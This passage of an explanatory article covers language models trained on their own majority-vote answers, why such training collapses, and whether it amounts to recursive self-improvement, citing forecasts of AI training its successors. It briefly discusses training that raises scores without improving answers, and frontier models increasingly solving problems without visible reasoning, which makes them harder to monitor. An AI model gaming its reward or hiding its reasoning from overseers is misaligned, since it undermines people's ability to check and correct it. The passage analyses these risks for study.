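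*MM-Zero* (2026) describes a similar system for questions about images, which was still improving when the experiment ended. The average visual mathematics score of an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 50.7% to 54.1% after three rounds, and average accuracy reached 56.6% after five. Five rounds are too few to rule out a later decline, but they show that improvement does not always stop after three.

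The effect of size matters because all these experiments used small open models. The largest in the TTRL experiments had 32 billion parameters, and the long runs that ended in collapse used models with 8 billion or fewer. Size is not the only influence. He and colleagues compared seven models from three families, using settings chosen to cause collapse quickly, and the models lasted between 14 and 195 steps before collapsing. Those that lasted longer also tended to gain more from training on true labels. These results don't establish how long a leading commercial model would last.

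### Ways to prevent collapse

Drawing more samples for each vote seems an obvious remedy, but it only removes bad luck in the sampling. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, show this for a question with two possible answers. If each attempt is right with probability ρ, the chance that a vote of m samples misses the answer the model really favours is at most

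exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²).

For a model that is right 40% of the time, this limit is 0.52 with 33 samples and 0.006 with 257, so the larger vote is almost certain to pick the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues propose a method that makes more cautious updates when the vote is close. It equalled or beat the strongest rival in 24 of 30 comparisons. They say it targets the effects of sampling luck, because a confident wrong majority can't be distinguished from a correct one without outside information.

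Early stopping is simpler. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, and used their true labels to find the point in training where accuracy peaked. Performance on other test sets was close to its best at the same point. Stopping there requires few labels and preserves the gains, but doesn't extend them.

They also tried LMSI's approach of taking all the labels from the original model and never updating them. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy. This seems to conflict with Zuo and colleagues' argument that continued improvement depends on fresh votes. A fixed label may be wrong, but the model can't make it easier to match by changing its own answers.

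Training on easier questions delayed the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of the DAPO questions on which the original model gave the most consistent answers, a selection that requires no labels. The model trained on these questions three times without collapsing, and its accuracy came close to that of training on the whole set with true labels. Of the remedies that need no answer key, this one lost the least accuracy.

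Small sets of questions are also safer. In runs of 600 steps, He and colleagues found that training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. The results for 32 and 512 held across three random seeds. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. Shafayat and colleagues offer another explanation for the stability they saw on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Once all the responses to a question agree, they earn the same reward, so the model has nothing to learn from them. With so few questions, the model soon reaches that point on all of them, and training effectively stops. This also limits the gains, and voting after this training was only modestly more accurate than voting with the original model.

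The remaining option is to check answers with something other than the model. A computer can run a program against tests, and a proof checker such as Lean can verify each step of a formal proof. *Absolute Zero* (2025) has one model both set and solve programming tasks, and verifies the answers by running code. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds tools to the vote itself, so that an answer that passes a check can beat a more popular wrong one. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) instead gives R-Zero's question-writer a few human-written examples to keep its questions from drifting.

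An outside check doesn't guarantee faster progress. In the comparison by Huang, Yu and colleagues, Absolute Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 46.4% on the mathematics benchmarks, less than R-Zero's 49.9%, although Absolute Zero trains on code, not mathematics. Outside checks should hold up over longer training, but there is still little direct evidence for this. A study by He and colleagues tested the idea on a puzzle where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy kept rising, with no collapse, but the model judged its own solutions, so the check was not really external. It worked because checking a sum is much easier than finding one. Even so, the 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two wordings of the checking prompt.

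Many tasks have no such check. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) give the examples of creative writing and open-ended questions, where several different answers may be good, in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. Developers can score these answers with another model or by agreement among samples, but the less a score depends on independent evidence, the more easily training can raise it without improving the answers.

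## Whether this counts as recursive self-improvement

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". In the 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, described an AI that improves by rewriting its own design. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert quotes him in *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026) on what happens when people give an AI the problem "redesign your own cognitive algorithms". The improvement is recursive because each redesign would make the AI better at the next one.

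### Reactions in 2022

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, applied the term to the PaLM experiment almost at once, in a newsletter headline that begins "Recursively self-improving LMs (!!!)" (*Import AI 308*, 31 October 2022). But he explained the result as a "capabilities overhang", meaning that language models could already do more than they appeared to, and researchers mostly needed ways to draw those abilities out. Gains of that kind run out once the hidden abilities are in use, whereas recursive improvement would keep producing new abilities.

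Thomas Woodside included the experiment in *A Year of AI Increasing AI Progress*, a list of 11 cases from 2022. In about half of them, researchers used a language model's output to improve language models. In other cases, NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to design nearly 13,000 circuits in its newest chips, and Google found that AI code completion made its engineers more productive. Woodside claimed only that AI was speeding up AI progress. That is easier to support than a claim of recursive self-improvement, because a system that designs circuits can help AI research without getting better at designing circuits.

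In online discussions of the paper, some readers doubted that it had much to do with recursive self-improvement. One pointed out that the older idea was about an AI improving its own architecture (the layout of the network and the calculations it performs), which the PaLM experiment left unchanged. But fine-tuning did change PaLM's parameters, and most of what a language model can do depends on those. A bigger difference from Yudkowsky's picture is that PaLM had no part in deciding how to change them. The researchers chose the voting rule, the training formats and the number of steps.

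The gains in "Large Language Models Can Self-Improve" came from one round of training, and the paper didn't test whether a second would add more. Another reader thought the variant in which the model writes its own questions might matter more than its smaller gains suggested, because it could keep running without people. Huang, Yu and colleagues later built such a loop in *R-Zero*, and their 4-billion-parameter model stopped improving after three rounds.

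A stronger objection is that the training may only make the model more consistent, since the model receives no new information apart from the prompt. Greater consistency helps only where the model's usual answer is already right. On GSM8K, it could explain the gain in single-answer accuracy but not the gain in majority-vote accuracy.

### Safety arguments about the paper

Some readers thought the result was good news for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. They argued mainly that the model improves through text that people can read. Fine-tuning moves a model towards its training examples, so researchers can inspect those examples and predict roughly how a round of training will change it. They would have much less to inspect in a system that adjusted its own parameters or learning rule directly. The method also gave researchers a form of self-improvement to experiment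 with while models were still too weak to be dangerous.

One reader compared the method to iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Under this proposal, developers would give a model extra resources, such as more time or many copies working together, then train a new model to reach the resulting answers unaided, and repeat the process with the new model. In LMSI, the 32 attempts and the vote are the amplification, and the fine-tuning is the distillation. The likeness is only partial because the copies in Christiano's proposal can divide a hard problem into easier parts, while PaLM attempted the same question separately each time.

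Readable output later helped Shafayat and colleagues find out how their model had collapsed. But nobody can read every sample in a training set of several hundred thousand, and written reasoning is informative only if the model relies on it. Two of LMSI's four training formats ask for only the answer, so the method partly teaches the model to answer without writing out its reasoning. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

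The opposing worry was that a learner without outside checks can reinforce its own errors. One reader cited physics cranks, who keep developing a theory because they can't tell how bad it is. Another imagined a schoolchild who practises whichever mathematical skills feel right, whether or not they are correct. The reply was that learners can judge their own attempts once they have some competence, and that some subjects provide a better check. For example, a child stacking blocks sees them fall, and a mathematician can verify a proof formally. Majority voting provides no such outside check. PaLM was competent enough for one round to help, but the later collapses support the worry for longer training.

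### What the term requires

By 2026 people were using "recursive self-improvement" to mean very different things. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, compared the definitions in a July 2026 note. All the definitions involved feedback from a model's capabilities to its improvement, but they differed on how much was required. Some people count any feedback at all. Lambert requires enough to make growth super-exponential, while Clark and his co-author Marina Favaro require growth to be fully autonomous. Clark's standard is therefore much stricter than it was in his 2022 headline.

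LMSI would meet the loosest definition if someone repeated it, because a more capable model produces better labels for the next round. PaLM gained far more from training on its own majority-vote answers than the much weaker UL2 did. But that definition is so broad that it would also cover any self-training method that runs for more than one round, including decades-old ones.

The demand for super-exponential growth is much harder to meet. Growth is exponential when a quantity always takes the same time to double, and super-exponential when the doubling time shrinks, say from 12 months to 9 and then to 6. *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, a post from December 2022, uses a simpler test based on nuclear fission, where each split atom can set off others. Let k be the intelligence an AI can gain by using one extra unit of intelligence. If the first round of improvement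 brings a gain g, the total gain after n rounds is

g · (1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹).

With k below 1, each round adds less than the last, and the total gain never exceeds g/(1 − k). For example, if the first gain is 10 and k = 0.5, the next gains are 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never exceeds 20. With k = 1.2, the gains grow from 10 to 12 to 14.4 and so on. A constant k above 1 gives exponential growth, so k itself would have to increase to meet Lambert's definition.

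The post calls fine-tuning on a model's own output "a rudimentary form of self-improvement". Its author predicted, with 65% confidence, that repeating the process would bring diminishing returns, and knew of no experiment that had measured this. However, Zelikman and colleagues had already repeated STaR, which uses true labels, until accuracy stopped rising. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 mostly support the prediction. Accuracy levelled off or fell as training continued, and no model kept improving at an increasing rate.

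Test scores are an imperfect measure of k, because accuracy can't pass 100% and gains on any fixed test must eventually shrink. A few rounds of growing gains would also be weak evidence of recursive self-improvement. In a simple model of sharpening, each round doubles the odds of the most common answer, so an answer that starts with a probability of 10% rises to 18%, 31%, 47%, 64% and 78% over five rounds. The gains grow for the first four rounds, even though the process has a ceiling from the start, and shrink in the fifth.

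Under the strictest definition, recursive self-improvement means that an AI system can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic uses this definition in *When AI builds itself* (2026) and writes that "we are not there yet". Neither LMSI nor R-Zero comes close to meeting it, because people designed the training in both.

Yudkowsky's version also requires the procedure for improving the AI to improve. LMSI's procedure is fixed, so a second round would start from a better model but would use the same sampling, vote and four formats. The researchers themselves chose the higher sampling temperature for the trained PaLM's votes. R-Zero comes closer, because training also improves the copy of the model that writes the questions, but the scoring formula and the rule for discarding questions stay the same.

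### AI systems that do AI research

"Recursive self-improvement" now usually refers to AI systems that do the work of AI researchers. On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) defines it as "when AI systems help train their successors". He noticed that OpenAI, in an article about its own research, used the abbreviation RSI without spelling it out.

This loop differs from LMSI in what the AI can change and how it learns whether the change helped. In LMSI, PaLM supplied answers, and a fixed rule turned them into training data. An AI agent doing research can write new training code, choose other data or try a different architecture, then run the experiment and measure the result. That measurement is a check from outside the model, whereas LMSI relied on a vote among the model's own answers. Training a model on its own answers could be one of the techniques the agent tries.

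In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) uses evidence from PostTrainBench, a benchmark that tests part of this ability. An AI agent has to fine-tune a small language model to score as well as possible on a test such as GSM8K. By April 2026 the best agents reached an average score of 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions that the small models' own developers had fine-tuned. Progress was much faster on another task, in which Anthropic asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small language model. The average speedup rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the program four times faster.

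In May 2026 Clark estimated about a 60% chance that a frontier model would be able to train its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, and gave a 30% chance for 2027. He thought AI could already do most, perhaps all, of the engineering. He was less sure it could come up with the creative ideas that research sometimes needs, so he didn't expect the change sooner.

Clark also used numbers to illustrate how uncorrected errors could build up. If an alignment method were 99.9% accurate each time one model built the next, its accuracy would fall to about 95% after 50 generations (0.999⁵⁰) and about 61% after 500. This assumes that every generation adds the same share of new errors and that nobody fixes any of them. Real errors could be easier to catch, or they could grow faster if a flawed model also does the checking.

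Companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposes this share as one of three measures for the public to follow, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how companies divide their computing power. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised the work. Campbell (2026) reported the figure for the technology site Engadget in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and has no outside check.

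METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined AI's effect on the company's progress. According to a summary by the science-education group Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI, which mainly helped human researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training. Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

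Doubling the pace of progress once is feedback, but not yet self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose AI cuts the time needed to build the next model from 12 months to 6. If the new model helps researchers no more than the old one did, its successor will also take 6 months, and progress will be faster but steady. Progress keeps accelerating only if each new model cuts that time further, to 4 months and then to 3.

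Lambert expects friction to prevent this. He accepts that AI models are becoming central to AI development, but he predicts roughly linear progress, which he calls "lossy self-improvement". One reason is that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test, while the best researchers balance many goals. Another is that companies have limited computing power, and people will keep deciding who gets it.

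He also doubts that thousands of agents can work usefully on one problem. Agents built from the same model tend to suggest similar solutions, much as extra votes from one model can't correct a mistake that most of its attempts share. People also have to direct the agents, and Lambert illustrates the effect of such bottlenecks with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI makes a share f of the work N times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

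1 / [(1 − f) + f/N].

When f is 90%, the project can't become more than 10 times faster, however fast the AI is. At 99% the limit rises to 100 times, so Lambert's argument holds only while a substantial part of the work still needs people.

The METR researchers who compared the definitions are less confident that progress will stay steady. They considered several possible bottlenecks, including shortages of data, computing power and experiments, but did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them, so they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They were least sure how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, and they want AI companies to release more data that would help to estimate this.
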